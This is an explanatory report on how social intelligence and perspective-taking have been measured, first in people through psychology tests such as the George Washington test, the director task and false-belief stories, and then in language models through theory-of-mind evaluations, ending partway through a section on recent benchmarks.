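# Social intelligence in AI agents: measuring perspective-taking, emotion reading and communication breakdown

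## What is social intelligence, and why has it been hard to measure?

Social intelligence is the ability to understand other people and to act well in dealings with them. Psychologists have tried to measure it since the 1920s, at first with written tests and later with photographs, video clips and staged conversations. Since about 2022, researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) have given many of the same tests, along with new ones, to language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. People now ask these programs for help with quarrels and worries as well as spreadsheets, so it matters how well a model can work out what the person typing knows, wants and feels. The tests borrowed from psychology are hard to rely on for this because psychologists never fully agreed on what they measure in people.

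Most researchers still start from the definition of social intelligence given by Edward Thorndike, an educational psychologist at Columbia University. In *Intelligence and Its Uses*, an article for a general magazine, Thorndike (1920) argued that nobody has one fixed amount of one kind of intelligence. Abstract intelligence meant skill with ideas and symbols, and mechanical intelligence meant skill with things such as a lathe or a boat. Social intelligence was the ability "to understand and manage men and women, boys and girls", and so "to act wisely in human relations".

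The definition has two halves, understanding other people and acting wisely with them, which call for different evidence. A test-taker can show understanding by answering questions, but acting wisely happens in interaction with people who respond. Thorndike's examples mostly concern acting, such as the best mechanic in a factory who fails as a foreman, or the successful politician who would also have made a good salesman, hotel clerk or confidence man. The last example shows that the ability does not imply kindness. Later psychologists mostly kept only one half of the definition. In *Social Intelligence*, a review of attempts to measure the ability, Weis and Süß (2005) found only one other definition, from 1933, that covered both understanding and conduct.

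Social intelligence is a construct, an ability or trait that nobody can observe directly and that psychologists infer from behaviour. To study a construct, they have to operationalise it, or turn it into a task and a scoring rule. This work was well under way for abstract intelligence by 1920, when the US Army had already tested nearly two million recruits. Thorndike expected social intelligence to be difficult to test. An examiner could show a child photographs of women and ask which of them was worried, but Thorndike doubted that pictures could safely substitute for people. He thought social intelligence was easy to see in nurseries, barracks and salesrooms but hard to measure in a laboratory, because it needs human beings to respond to, time to adapt, and "face, voice, gesture, and mien as tools".

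### The George Washington test

Test builders used pencil and paper anyway. In the 1920s, Fred Moss and colleagues developed the George Washington Social Intelligence Test, using a shorter definition of social intelligence as the ability to get along with others. The revised version that Weis and Süß describe had five subtests, which people could complete without meeting anyone. Test-takers solved social problems, picked out faces they had studied earlier, marked statements about human behaviour as true or false, chose which of four mental states lay behind a remark, and selected the best ending for a joke.

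Scores on the George Washington test closely followed verbal ability. Weis and Süß report correlations of up to .70 between the test and tests of verbal intelligence, on a scale that runs from −1 through 0 (no relation) to 1 (a perfect match). Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that two sets of scores have in common, which is about half for a correlation of .70. The test showed no convincing agreement with other measures of social intelligence.

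Both facts bear on construct validity, which is how well a test measures the construct it is named after. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, set out how to check it. Convergent validity is evidence that different tests of the same construct agree, and this evidence is stronger when the tests use more dissimilar methods. Discriminant validity is evidence that a test does not merely measure some other construct, such as verbal ability. If a written quiz on manners and ratings by friends single out the same people as socially intelligent, the two measures converge. But if a vocabulary test singles out those people just as well, the results do not show that social intelligence is distinct from verbal ability.

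Campbell and Fiske also pointed out that every score reflects both the trait being measured and the method used to measure it. Scores on two written tests may correlate because the tests measure the same ability, or because some people are good at written tests. To tell these explanations apart, a researcher has to measure at least two traits, each by at least two methods, and compare the correlations.

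Campbell and Fiske's "classic instance" of a test that failed was the George Washington test. In 1936, Robert L. Thorndike, Edward's son, had compared its five subtests with five from a companion test of "mental alertness", or ordinary academic intelligence. Campbell and Fiske took three subtests from each test and matched them by type of task: memory, comprehension and vocabulary. For example, they paired recognising the mental state behind a remark with the vocabulary subtest.

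| Pair of subtests | Correlations |
|---|---|
| Two social subtests | .23, .30, .31 |
| A social and an academic subtest, same kind of task | .31, .47, .48 |
| A social and an academic subtest, different kinds of task | .29, .30, .31, .35, .35, .40 |
| Two academic subtests | .38, .48, .58 |

The numbers in the top row are lower than those in the two rows beneath it, when they should be higher if the social subtests shared an ability of their own. Memory for names and faces correlated more closely with vocabulary (.30) than with the recognition of mental states (.23). Campbell and Fiske then treated memory, comprehension and vocabulary as the traits, and "social" and "abstract" as two sorts of material for testing them. In this analysis, comprehension and vocabulary came out passably well, so the George Washington test was a better test of reading and word knowledge than of social intelligence.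 Campbell and Fiske acknowledged that Robert Thorndike had not designed the study for this analysis, but his own factor analysis of all ten subtests pointed the same way.

In *‘That Woman’*, the psychologist Landy describes the research from 1920 to the early 1960s as a largely mindless search for anything that correlated with the test. Landy also notes that people still gave the test after most serious specialists in testing had written it off.

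### Guilford's thirty abilities

J. P. Guilford, who ran a large aptitude project at the University of Southern California, took the opposite approach, first mapping all intellectual abilities and then having tests written to measure them. He defined each ability by an operation, a content and a product. An operation is what the mind does, such as remembering or evaluating, a content is the kind of material it works on, and a product is the form of the result, such as a class or a relation. Five operations, four contents and six products give 120 abilities. Guilford's version of social intelligence was the 30 abilities (5 × 6) with "behavioral" content. Weis (2008), in *Theory and Measurement of Social Intelligence as a Cognitive Performance Construct*, quotes his definition of this content as "essentially nonverbal information, involved in human interactions", which makes people aware of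 their own and others' thoughts, desires, moods and intentions.

Testing how people understand nonverbal information required nonverbal tests. Maureen O'Sullivan, a member of the team, recalled in a reply printed with Landy's history that she and Richard de Mille built 23 tests from photographs, sounds, cartoons and drawings during a five-year project. They published six. In Expression Grouping, the test-taker sees three facial expressions and chooses a fourth that belongs with them. In Missing Cartoons, the test-taker fills a gap in a comic strip so that the story makes sense. In Social Translations, the only published test that relied on words, the test-taker reads a remark made between two people, perhaps a parent and child, and picks the pair for whom the same remark would mean something else.

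These tests came nearer to Thorndike's idea than a quiz about jokes, but they covered at most twelve of the thirty social abilities in Guilford's own model, because the team wrote social tests for only two of his five operations. The published tests also dealt only with understanding people, as O'Sullivan and her co-authors recognised, and test-takers never had to act towards anyone.

O'Sullivan and Guilford hoped the picture tests would isolate a separate ability, and they reported no substantial correlations with general intelligence. The later findings collected by Weis and Süß are mixed. Probst gave the picture tests in 1982 and found support for an independent ability, but his factor analysis (a statistical method that groups scores that rise and fall together) found no common social factor across different methods of assessment. In 1991, Riggio, Messamer and Throckmorton gave a later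 set of Guilford's tests, along with a standard vocabulary test and a questionnaire in which people rated their own social skills. Scores on the picture tests grouped with vocabulary scores and were almost unrelated to the self-ratings. This repeats the George Washington result with tests that contain hardly any sentences, so written language cannot fully explain it.

Other picture tests did better. Barnes and Sternberg showed people photographs of a man and a woman and asked whether the two were a real couple or strangers posing as one. Scores correlated with self-reported social competence but not significantly with academic intelligence. A similar study by Sternberg and Smith did not find the same clear pattern. Weis notes that data never fully confirmed the structure of Guilford's wider scheme. Work on the social part of that scheme had petered out by the early 1970s, which O'Sullivan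 attributed to cumbersome video, computers that could handle only thirty variables at a time, and the demands of personal life.

### Watching people instead

Some psychologists tested social intelligence by putting people into a social situation instead of asking them questions about one. In 1983, Ford and Tisak interviewed participants and had judges rate how effectively each of them spoke, how appropriately they responded to the interviewer, and whether their nonverbal behaviour suited the occasion. They also collected ratings of social skill from the participants and from people who knew them, and measured academic intelligence. By Weis and Süß's account, the social measures correlated more with one another than with the academic ones and formed a separate factor, which was a clear result after sixty years of unclear findings.

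The same study provides one of the few figures on criterion validity, which is evidence that a test score goes with an outcome that matters outside the test. Kang, Day and Meara (2005), in *Social and Emotional Intelligence*, report that the social measures accounted for 18% of the variation in how well people came across in the interview, against 13% for the academic tests. The advantage is small, and its meaning depends on how the interview ratings are interpreted. Kang, Day and Meara treat the judges' ratings as the outcome to predict, while Weis and Süß treat the same ratings as a measure of social intelligence. Validity figures need careful reading when researchers disagree about whether a behaviour is the ability or a result of it.

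In 1984, Frederiksen, Carlson and Ward studied a more specialised situation, in which participants played a doctor interviewing a patient. The ratings covered behaviours such as greeting the patient and putting them at ease, asking about emotional problems, inviting questions and expressing understanding. Few of these ratings correlated substantially with academic intelligence, and some correlations were negative, meaning that academically stronger participants tended to do worse. This looks like strong evidence of discriminant validity, but Weis and Süß were uneasy about it because most psychologists expect any genuine form of intelligence to correlate at least slightly with other kinds.

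The interview studies have two limitations. Interviews are an unusual and narrow part of social life. The studies also tended to measure academic intelligence with tests and social intelligence with ratings, and Kang and colleagues warn that this design confounds the trait with the method. Scores may separate because the abilities differ or because tests and ratings are different kinds of measure. Brown and Anthony showed in 1990 how strong this effect can be. They collected test scores, self-ratings and peer ratings, and the factors that emerged were academic intelligence, peer ratings and self-ratings. Social behaviour and personality should have formed separate factors, but they grouped together within each source of ratings.

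Stricker and Rock came closest to measuring both halves of Thorndike's definition in a single test. Participants in their 1990 study watched videos of a subordinate talking to a manager, then replied aloud as the manager and separately wrote down what they thought was going on. The various measures of social intelligence correlated with each other at −.08 to .37, and the written part correlated with verbal intelligence at .30. People who describe a situation well on paper may therefore do so partly because they write well, and it isn't safe to assume they would also handle it well.

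### Why written tests resemble academic ones

Weis and Süß offer an explanation for much of this record. Drawing on earlier work by Schneider, Ackerman and Kanfer, they argue that a social task overlaps with an academic test to the degree that its material is unfamiliar, its material goes against people's expectations, and its format is highly structured. Written tests tend to have all three features. People read a description one word at a time, in a fixed order, whereas they take in a real scene all at once through several senses. Test-takers have to decode the description, hold it in mind and choose among given answers, which are the skills that school exams reward. In 1937, Robert Thorndike and Stein wondered "whether any test which is predominantly verbal can measure social ability". Psychologists kept writing verbal tests, and 23 of the 47 tests and subtests in Weis's database of social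 intelligence and related abilities used written material.

Weis and Süß tested their explanation in a small study with written, pictorial and video tasks. They used confirmatory factor analysis, in which a researcher specifies in advance which abilities and methods should underlie each score, then checks how well the data fit. After accounting for a factor that only the written tasks shared, they found three social abilities: understanding people, remembering social information, and knowing how to handle situations. The three correlated with each other at between .42 and .50, as parts of one larger ability should. As in most earlier work, the performance tests did not agree with people's own reports of their social skills.

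Other studies that separated trait from method found mixed results. Wong and colleagues found in 1995 that a factor for social perception correlated at .67 with academic intelligence but at only .54 with how well people handled a first conversation with a stranger of the other sex. In a second study, social insight and social knowledge were distinct from academic intelligence. Kang and colleagues, two of whom had worked on this research, put the correlations among social abilities at .30 to .63 and those between social and academic abilities at .13 to .79. They conclude that the two kinds of intelligence are distinct, because every statistical model that merged them all into one fitted the data badly. That seems right, but the two can still overlap a lot, and the amount of overlap changes with the tasks a researcher chooses.

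This matters for language models, which both read and answer test items as text. People can partly rely on verbal ability instead of social ability when answering written items, and handling written language is what language models do best. A high score on such a test therefore has at least two possible explanations. The model may track what the characters know and feel, or it may be very good at the reading comprehension that the test also requires. Human data give little help in choosing between these explanations because the two skills tend to occur together in people.

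The written medium, however, is less of a flaw in a test for a text chatbot than in a test for a person. A written description is a poor substitute for a room with other people in it, but a chatbot's real encounters are typed conversations, where the user's words are nearly all it has to go on. Of the conditions that Thorndike listed, a chat supplies a human being to respond to and time to adapt, but lacks the face, the voice and the gestures. The fixed structure remains a flaw for both, because real messages don't come with four possible readings, exactly one of them correct.

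### Social intelligence as knowledge

The word "intelligence" can mean an ability to learn and reason or a body of information, as in the name of the Central Intelligence Agency (Kihlstrom and Cantor, 2000, *Social Intelligence*). Test builders had assumed the first meaning and modelled their work on the IQ test. In 1987, Nancy Cantor and John Kihlstrom proposed that this was a mistake and defined social intelligence as a person's fund of knowledge about the social world.

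This fund of knowledge includes declarative knowledge, the facts a person can state, and procedural knowledge, the know-how a person shows in action. People draw on both as they pursue what the handbook chapter *Social Intelligence* (2019) calls important life tasks. On this view, it makes little sense to rank everybody on one scale. What somebody knows about comforting a friend may be no use in a pay negotiation, and two people may handle the same quarrel differently and both do it well. Cantor and Kihlstrom therefore preferred open-ended questions to items with a single right answer. On this view, researchers also no longer need to settle whether social intelligence is distinct from general intelligence applied to social situations, a persistent problem for the ability tradition.

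Social knowledge is hard to test because it varies with culture and situation. A tester has to decide whose knowledge counts as correct and in which settings. Weis left it out of her test battery for that reason, although it was part of the model of social intelligence that she and Süß had proposed.

The knowledge view is appealing for language models because they learn from an enormous amount of writing about how people live together. A good model can explain the etiquette of a funeral or the usual stages of a divorce, and few would deny that models have a great deal of this declarative knowledge. Procedural knowledge is harder to test with a quiz because, according to Kihlstrom and Cantor, people cannot recall it explicitly, so one would have to watch the model interact with somebody.

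### What AI researchers mean by the term

Researchers in AI have borrowed much of this vocabulary. Mathur, Liang and Morency (2024), in *Advancing Social Intelligence in AI Agents*, define socially intelligent agents as ones that can sense, perceive, reason about, learn from and respond to the feelings, behaviour and thinking of other agents, human or artificial. Five of the six competencies they list come from Weis and Süß's model of social intelligence in people: social perception, knowledge, memory, reasoning and creativity. They added social interaction, the ability to engage with others in a way that both sides shape together, which restored the half of Thorndike's definition that most tests had dropped.

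Mathur and colleagues borrowed the term "social creativity" from Weis and Süß but changed its meaning. For Weis and Süß, it meant coming up with many different interpretations of a situation, or many solutions to it, and they scored people on the number and variety of their answers. Mathur and colleagues use it to mean counterfactual reasoning about social situations and equate it with theory of mind, the ability to attribute mental states such as beliefs, desires and intentions to others. A person could be good at one and poor at the other. The human evidence behind the list is also limited, since Weis and Süß's first test of their model covered only three of its five parts. The six competencies may still be a good guide to what an agent needs, but the studies of people don't show that they describe what goes on in a machine.

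In *The SURE Framework*, Hernandez, Cutrell and colleagues at Microsoft divide social intelligence into four abilities, which are sensing a user's state of mind and feelings, understanding the user's beliefs and intentions, remembering preferences and past exchanges, and engaging with suitable timing and tone. They argue that a lack of social intelligence, more than any weakness in reasoning, keeps today's agents from being genuine collaborators. This is a research programme, and that claim would still need to be confirmed by measurement.

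This report is about language-model agents. A language model produces text in reply to text. It becomes an agent when it pursues a goal over several turns or actions, with people or other agents. For example, it might plan a trip by questioning the traveller, searching for flights and writing to a hotel. Social demands grow with the number of turns. A program can answer a single question by reading it literally, but an agent that works for someone all afternoon has to notice when the person wrongly assumes it knows something, loses patience, or means a different date from the one it understood.

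Those three failures correspond to three parts of social intelligence that researchers can test in both people and models. Perspective-taking is working out what another person sees, knows, believes or wants when it differs from one's own view, and it belongs to the understanding half of Thorndike's definition. Emotion belongs to both halves, because a person can name a feeling correctly and still respond to it badly. It became a separate field in 1990, when Salovey and Mayer described emotional intelligence as a subset of social intelligence. Communication breakdown is a point in a conversation at which understanding fails, whether or not the parties notice. Recovering from it takes action as well as understanding, and researchers can observe real breakdowns in typed conversations without using actors or photographs. Other parts of human social intelligence apply less well to AI agents.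 For example, memory for faces has little bearing on an agent that sees only text.

Even in people, skill in one of these parts does not guarantee skill in another. In a 1998 study cited by Weis and Süß, Davies, Stankov and Roberts gave the same participants a video test of social perception and a test of reading emotion in faces. The two sets of scores correlated at −.09.

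## How do psychologists test whether people can take another's perspective?

Psychologists use the term perspective-taking for quite different abilities, from realising that someone across the table cannot see the front of a card to guessing what a spouse thinks about the police. Some tests measure how well people can judge what another person sees, others what that person knows or believes, and others what that person thinks and feels in general. The best-known tests were first designed for young children, and researchers had to make them harder or change the scoring to detect differences between adults.

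### What another person sees

In the 1940s and 1950s, Jean Piaget and Bärbel Inhelder showed children a model of three mountains and asked how it would look to someone sitting elsewhere. Young children tended to describe their own view. John Flavell and colleagues later split perspective-taking into two levels. Level 1 is knowing whether another person can see something, and Level 2 is knowing how it looks to them.

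A Level 1 test can use a card with a cat on one side and a dog on the other. The child sees the cat and has to say which animal the adult opposite sees. Children as young as three can do this, according to *The use of embodied self-rotation for visual and spatial perspective-taking*. To test Level 2, an experimenter lays a drawing of a turtle flat on the table and asks the child whether the experimenter sees it standing on its feet or lying on its back. Both see the same turtle, so knowing which objects the experimenter can see isn't enough to answer. Children start to answer correctly at around four, according to *Left inferior-parietal lobe activity in perspective tasks*.

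The difference in age suggests that the levels need different skills. For Level 2, people may have to imagine moving to the other side of the table, whereas for Level 1 they may only need to check whether something blocks the other person's line of sight. *Spontaneous Perspective Taking in Humans?* suggests that Level 1 isn't perspective-taking at all, because taking a perspective requires representing how things look from it.

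### What another person believes

The standard test of understanding beliefs is the false-belief task. *Perspective Mistaking* (Eyal, Steffel and Epley, 2018) uses a version for adults borrowed from Birch and Bloom. In this version, a girl called Vicki puts her violin in a blue container and goes outside to play. While she is away, her sister Denise moves the violin to a red container and rearranges the room. Participants then predict where Vicki will look first when she comes back.

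To answer correctly, the test-taker has to combine three facts: Vicki wants the violin, she last saw it go into the blue container, and she did not see Denise move it. Vicki therefore believes the violin is still in the blue container and will look there. The test works only if this belief is false. If Denise had left the violin alone, a test-taker could answer correctly by reporting where it is, without thinking about Vicki.

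This is a first-order task because it concerns what someone believes about the world, whereas a second-order task concerns what someone believes about another person's belief. Suppose Vicki watches through the window as Denise moves the violin, and Denise does not notice her. Vicki will now look in the red container. The second-order question is where Denise thinks Vicki will look, and the answer is the blue one.

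Coburn, Bernstein and Begeer (2014) note that most children under four fail the first-order task and most pass by six. Passing does not prove that a child has thought about beliefs. A child might reason that Vicki did not see the move and so will get it wrong, which leaves only one possible answer when the story has two containers. The editorial *Theory of mind in relation to other cognitive abilities* summarises a study in which Pesch and colleagues tested this with 85 four- and five-year-olds. The children did worse when the story offered three or four options, and those who failed tended to choose an irrelevant option instead of the object's real location. They also did worse when the character's belief was true. Both results are consistent with children following what people have seen and expecting them to be wrong about the rest.

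To avoid asking questions, some researchers have tracked where toddlers look while they wait for a character to act. Early studies reported that 25-month-olds looked towards the place where the character wrongly believed an object was. Schuwerk, Priewasser and colleagues (2018), in *The robustness and generalizability of findings on spontaneous false belief sensitivity*, failed to reproduce this, first with 48 two- and three-year-olds and then with 78 children of the age originally tested.

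Adults find simple false-belief stories too easy, so Birch and Bloom asked them for percentages instead of a single choice. In the four experiments in which Eyal and colleagues used the violin story, adults given no special instructions estimated, on average, a 21% to 39% chance that Vicki would look first in the red container. They knew where the violin was, and this seems to have influenced their predictions about somebody who did not. Researchers have since also given false-belief stories to language models.

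### Using what one knows about a speaker

Someone may know that another person lacks information and still forget to allow for it. The director task tests whether listeners use this knowledge while following instructions. In *Taking Perspective in Conversation*, Keysar, Barr and colleagues (2000) seated two people on either side of an upright grid of sixteen slots, some of which held everyday objects. One person, the director, told the other how to rearrange the objects. Covers on a few slots hid their contents from the director but not from the listener. The director was really a research assistant following a script.

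In one arrangement, the listener could see three candles and the director only two. The director asked for "the small candle", meaning the smaller of those two, but the smallest of the three was hidden from the director. A listener who kept to common ground, the knowledge that both people know they share, would ignore the hidden candle. Listeners reached for the hidden object in 23% of such trials and moved it in 17%. When the hidden object was irrelevant, such as a toy monkey, nobody reached for it. Eye-tracking showed that even listeners who chose correctly were often tempted. They settled on the right object about a second and a half later, on average, when the hidden object also fit the request.

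To test whether listeners had lost track of what the director could see, Keysar and colleagues ran a second experiment in which listeners put the objects in the covered slots themselves. Listeners still reached for those objects in 20% of trials. In *Limits on theory of mind use in adults*, Keysar, Lin and Barr (2003) had listeners hide an object in a bag, so that only they knew what it was. When the director said "the tape", meaning a cassette in plain view, some listeners moved a bag containing a roll of sticky tape. Listeners tried to move the hidden object in 30% of cases, and 71% of listeners did so at least once in four attempts. It made no difference whether the director had a false belief about what was in the bag.

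*Error rate on the director's task* divides perspective-taking into three steps, which are inferring another person's perspective, holding it in mind and using it to choose a response. The bag experiment suggests that people fail at the last step, since the listeners had hidden the object themselves moments earlier, but the same paper also cites evidence that people fail at the first.

The high error rates are partly due to the scripted instructions. *Conversational expectations account for apparent limits on theory of mind use* (Hawkins and Goodman, 2016) repeated the 2003 experiment online with pairs of real participants who typed to each other. With the original wording, listeners chose the hidden object in 43% of critical trials. When directors could choose their own words, this fell to 24%, or 10% excluding the two hardest sets of objects. For the candles, errors fell from six out of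 ten to one out of thirteen. Independent judges found that the scripted phrases fitted the hidden object at least as well as the intended one, while the directors' own phrases fitted the intended object much better.

Hawkins and Goodman argue that listeners expected a speaker who knew about the hidden objects to be careful, and that this expectation is itself a use of theory of mind. That explains part of the effect but doesn't fully excuse the listeners, because a director who has never seen the roll of tape cannot be asking for it, however vaguely she speaks. But the experiment does show that the 30% figure depends heavily on which objects the experimenter picks and who writes the instructions, so it isn't a general measure of adult self-centredness.

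People can also do well on the task without thinking about the director. If the covered slots are easy to spot, a listener can ignore them. Santiesteban and colleagues replaced the director with a picture of a camera and found similar performance, which suggests that people may solve the task by working out lines of sight. But *Why are there limits on theory of mind use?* (Apperly et al., 2010) found that adults made more errors when following a speaker's perspective than when following an arbitrary rule, so the speaker's presence seems to add some difficulty.

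Rubio-Fernández (2016), in *The director task*, objects that these computer versions used a drawn figure, which has no mind. She tested pairs of real people on small grids with one grey cell that the director supposedly could not see into. Halfway through, she let the directors see into it without telling the listeners. Directors started to say things like "the orange fish" when, as far as the listener knew, the director could see only one fish. Of 21 listeners, 16 came to suspect that the director could see into the grey cell, which required keeping track of what the director should know. Four of the remaining five said they had tried to ignore the cell. The usual scoring counts glances at hidden objects as failures, so listeners who ignore the cell would count as ideal perspective-takers, even though in this experiment they did not notice that the director could see into it.

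### Imagining and asking

Psychologists usually use questionnaires to measure perspective-taking in its broadest sense, as a general effort to understand what others think and feel. A widely used one is the Interpersonal Reactivity Index, which Mark Davis published in 1980. Seven of its 28 statements make up the perspective-taking scale, including one about trying to look at everybody's side of a disagreement before making a decision. People rate how well each statement describes them from 0 to 4, so perspective-taking scores range from 0 to 28.

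The scale measures how often people say they try to see things from another point of view. It doesn't test how accurately they judge another person's view, which may not match how often they try. Weis and Süß found little agreement between people's reports of their social skills and their performance on tests, so a high score is weak evidence that someone judges other people's views accurately.

The scale would still be informative if trying to imagine another person's view made people better at understanding it. When Eyal and colleagues described some of their experiments to 336 people, 68% expected participants told to take the other person's perspective to do better than participants given no such instruction. The researchers initially expected the same.

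Twenty-five experiments tested whether imagining another person's perspective helps people judge that person more accurately. The participants included strangers, couples and students in a mock performance review. They judged emotions from faces and postures, told real smiles from fake ones, spotted lies, or predicted which films, jokes and activities a partner would like. Those told to imagine the other person's perspective reported trying harder to do so, and they took longer in the tests with photographs and videos. Overall, they were slightly less accurate than the other participants, by 0.23 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.13 to 0.32). This difference is small and few of the individual experiments showed it clearly, so the results don't justify concluding that imagining does harm, but they also show no consistent benefit.

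The exception was the violin story, where the instruction made people less likely to answer from their own knowledge. The story guarantees that Vicki's view differs from the test-taker's, so anyone who distrusts their own view will do better. Outside such stories, people often agree. In an earlier study by Hoch, married people would have predicted each other's preferences more accurately if they had assumed that their spouse agreed with them about everything. Setting aside their own view only helps people if they replace it with something more accurate, and imagining another person's perspective gives them no new information.

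In the last experiment, Eyal and colleagues compared imagining a partner's perspective with asking the partner about it. They recruited 104 couples, who had been together for ten years on average. One partner predicted how much the other would agree with 20 statements, such as whether they would like to spend a year in London or Paris. Some predictors first spent five minutes writing about a day in their partner's life as if they were living it. Others spent the five minutes asking their partner about all or half of the statements, and later had to turn the spoken answers into ratings.

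| What the predictor did | Exact predictions out of 20 | Average error on a seven-point scale |
|---|---|---|
| Used any strategy | 4.9 | 1.46 |
| Imagined the partner's day | 4.0 | 1.71 |
| Asked about half the statements (two groups) | 6.4 and 7.4 | 1.21 and 1.15 |
| Asked about all the statements | 8.6 | 0.88 |

Asking helped because predictors could ask about the very statements on the test. People who asked about half the statements improved only on that half, so they had learned particular opinions and had not become better at reading their partner. Surprisingly, those who had asked were not significantly more confident than those who had imagined. On average, predictors thought they had predicted 13.7 statements exactly, when the true figure was 6.2.

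Only this one experiment tested asking, and people don't always tell the truth or know their own minds. But the result still matters for any test meant to predict how well someone handles a conversation. Test-takers can't ask Vicki what she believes, and the director task records which object a listener reaches for but gives no credit for asking "Which candle?", which would often be the best response in a real conversation. A test for dialogue should therefore check whether someone recognises that they need to ask, as well as how well they guess. The couples' confidence suggests that people can't rely on feeling unsure to tell them when to ask.

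### Do the tests agree?

If these tests measure one ability, people who do well on one should tend to do well on the others. *The theory of mind construct in adulthood* supports this expectation, arguing that concepts such as belief, desire, perception and emotion form a connected explanation of why people act, and that different tasks all draw on it. For example, we can explain Vicki's search, and her surprise at finding the container empty, only by combining what she wanted, believed and saw.

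There is little evidence that different theory-of-mind tests agree with one another. Warnell and Redcay (2019), in *Minimal coherence among varied theory of mind measures in childhood and adulthood*, gave a range of these tests to preschoolers, school-aged children and adults. The correlations between tests were minimal at every age. This was not simply because the tests were too easy, since scores varied widely on each one.

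Scores on two of the most popular tests are barely correlated. In the Strange Stories test, people explain remarks in short stories, such as jokes, lies and figures of speech. In Reading the Mind in the Eyes, they look at 36 photographs of the area around a person's eyes and pick one of four words for what the person is thinking or feeling. *Empirical Failures of the Claim That Autistic People Lack a Theory of Mind* (Gernsbacher and Yergeau, 2019) reports an average correlation of .089 between the two tests across 27 samples, which means that their scores share less than 1% of their variation.

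Poor measurement could hide a stronger relationship. A test's reliability is the share of variation in its scores that does not come from chance. In the standard model, the observed correlation equals the true correlation multiplied by the square root of the product of the two tests' reliabilities. If both reliabilities were .5, a perfect correlation would show up as .5. For a perfect correlation to show up as .089, both reliabilities would have to be about .09, which would make the scores nearly all noise. Studies often don't report the reliability of adult theory-of-mind tests, so noise may well lower the observed correlation, but it is unlikely to explain the whole gap between .089 and a perfect correlation.

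Another possibility is that many of the tests do not measure theory of mind. Quesque and Rossetti (2020), in *What Do Theory-of-Mind Tasks Actually Measure?*, reviewed the classic tests and concluded that most do not require people to represent another person's mental state, and some do not require them to represent any mental state. In the tasks above, for example, a child can pass a two-container story by assuming that anyone who missed the move will be wrong, and an adult can pass the director task by ignoring the covered slots. If people pass different tests by different shortcuts, there is no reason to expect their scores to agree.

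Defenders of the tests can reply that theory of mind has several components and that each test measures some of them. Children master Level 1 before Level 2, and adults who can infer what a director knows may still fail to use it. Explaining a white lie and naming the expression in a pair of eyes might likewise be separate, real skills. Warnell and Redcay suggest that understanding others may be a multidimensional process. This seems the most plausible explanation for the weak correlations, but it would also mean that a researcher who has given only a false-belief test can't report the result as a measure of somebody's theory of mind as a whole.

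The claim that two tests disagree because they measure different components also needs evidence, since it could be made about any pair of tests that disagree. Campbell and Fiske's check applies here too. A written false-belief story and an acted one should rank people in much the same order, even if the Eyes test ranks them differently.

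## Can language models take another's perspective, and do they act on it?

Language models now usually answer correctly when asked what a character in a story knows or believes. They are less reliable when they have to use a belief that nobody has mentioned, either to predict what the character will do or to choose their own next move. Researchers turned to this second ability after an argument over whether models that passed false-belief tests were tracking beliefs at all.

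### The argument over false-belief stories

In early 2023, the psychologist Michal Kosinski gave several language models stories like the one about Vicki's violin. In one of them, a bag full of popcorn is labelled "chocolate". Sam finds the bag, cannot see inside it and reads the label. When GPT-3.5, then one of the newest models, had to complete sentences about Sam, it gave a 100% probability that she would find popcorn when she opened the bag, and a 99% probability that she believed beforehand that it held chocolate. *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (Hu, Sosa and Ullman, 2025) reports that GPT-4 later solved 75% of Kosinski's tasks, about as many as six-year-old children do. The models could not simply have memorised the answers, because a research assistant who did not know the hypothesis had written forty new stories, as *Understanding Large Language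 Models* (2026) recounts.

Kosinski thought this meant psychologists had to either accept that the models have theory of mind or rethink the false-belief stories they have been using to test children for it. He chose the first option.

In *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, Ullman (2023) changed a few words in the stories. When the bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" was transparent, GPT-3.5 still gave a 95% probability that Sam believed it held chocolate. The probability was 98% when Sam could not read, 97% when a friend she believed had told her to ignore the label, and 87% when she had filled the bag and written the label herself. In another story, Mark moves a cat from a basket to a box while John is out. GPT-3.5 gave a 99% probability that Mark thought the cat was still in the basket.

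Most of these changes turn a false belief into a true one. GPT-3.5's errors look much like those of the children in Pesch and colleagues' study, who seemed to expect anyone in such a story to be wrong. Ullman argued that errors like these should outweigh a high average score, because a machine that answers a hundred easy multiplications and then fails at 213 × 261 has not learned to multiply. He also rejected Kosinski's choice between two options, arguing that a test can be valid for people and still be weak evidence about a machine if there is reason to think the machine reaches its answers differently.

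The multiplication example shows that something is missing but not what. To find out, Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024) altered the transparent-bag story step by step in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*. Their results suggest that models often failed because they did not infer that someone who sees a transparent container will recognise what is in it. If so, the mistake comes before any reasoning about beliefs, and a model might reason correctly from a wrong assumption about what Sam knows.

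A simpler weakness of Kosinski's original stories was that the character's belief was always false. Shapira, Levy and colleagues (2023), in *Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?*, added versions with true beliefs and versions with Ullman's changes, making 183 questions from 40 stories. Models did worse on the altered versions. The researchers also gave 15 models six kinds of social test, and the results varied widely. One model scored 96% on questions about the behaviour of animated shapes, but on stories about social blunders, no model did better than a program that always gives the most common answer.

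*Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* (Strachan and colleagues, 2024), the broadest of the early comparisons with people, tested GPT and LLaMA2 models against 1,907 participants. GPT-4 matched or beat people at recognising indirect requests, false beliefs and misdirection, but it did poorly on faux pas stories. For example, a guest might say they like every cake except apple pie, unaware that their hosts have just baked one. LLaMA2 beat people on this test. When the researchers varied how likely the speaker was to know the awkward fact, LLaMA2's advantage proved illusory, possibly because it tended to assume ignorance whatever the story. GPT-4 seemed able to infer that the speaker did not know, but it tended not to commit to that conclusion.

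These results gave some support to both sides of the argument. It is hard to think of one trick that would explain GPT-4's scores on misdirection, hints and false beliefs together. But the altered stories showed that a model could pass the standard version by recognising the type of story, and the faux pas scores were misleading for both families of models. Nobody yet had good evidence about how the models arrived at their answers. Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026), in *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task*, have since found parts of one model that respond to false beliefs and to any other mismatch between a representation and the world, such as an out-of-date photograph.

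### Which tasks are still hard

Models have improved a lot since then. *CogToM* (Tong, Yue and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 models on more than 8,000 multiple-choice questions based on 46 types of psychological task. Early models such as Llama 2 got 45% to 55% right, while the best models of late 2025, including GPT-5.1 and Qwen3-Max, got more than 80%. Many of the questions based on older types of task are now too easy to distinguish between models.

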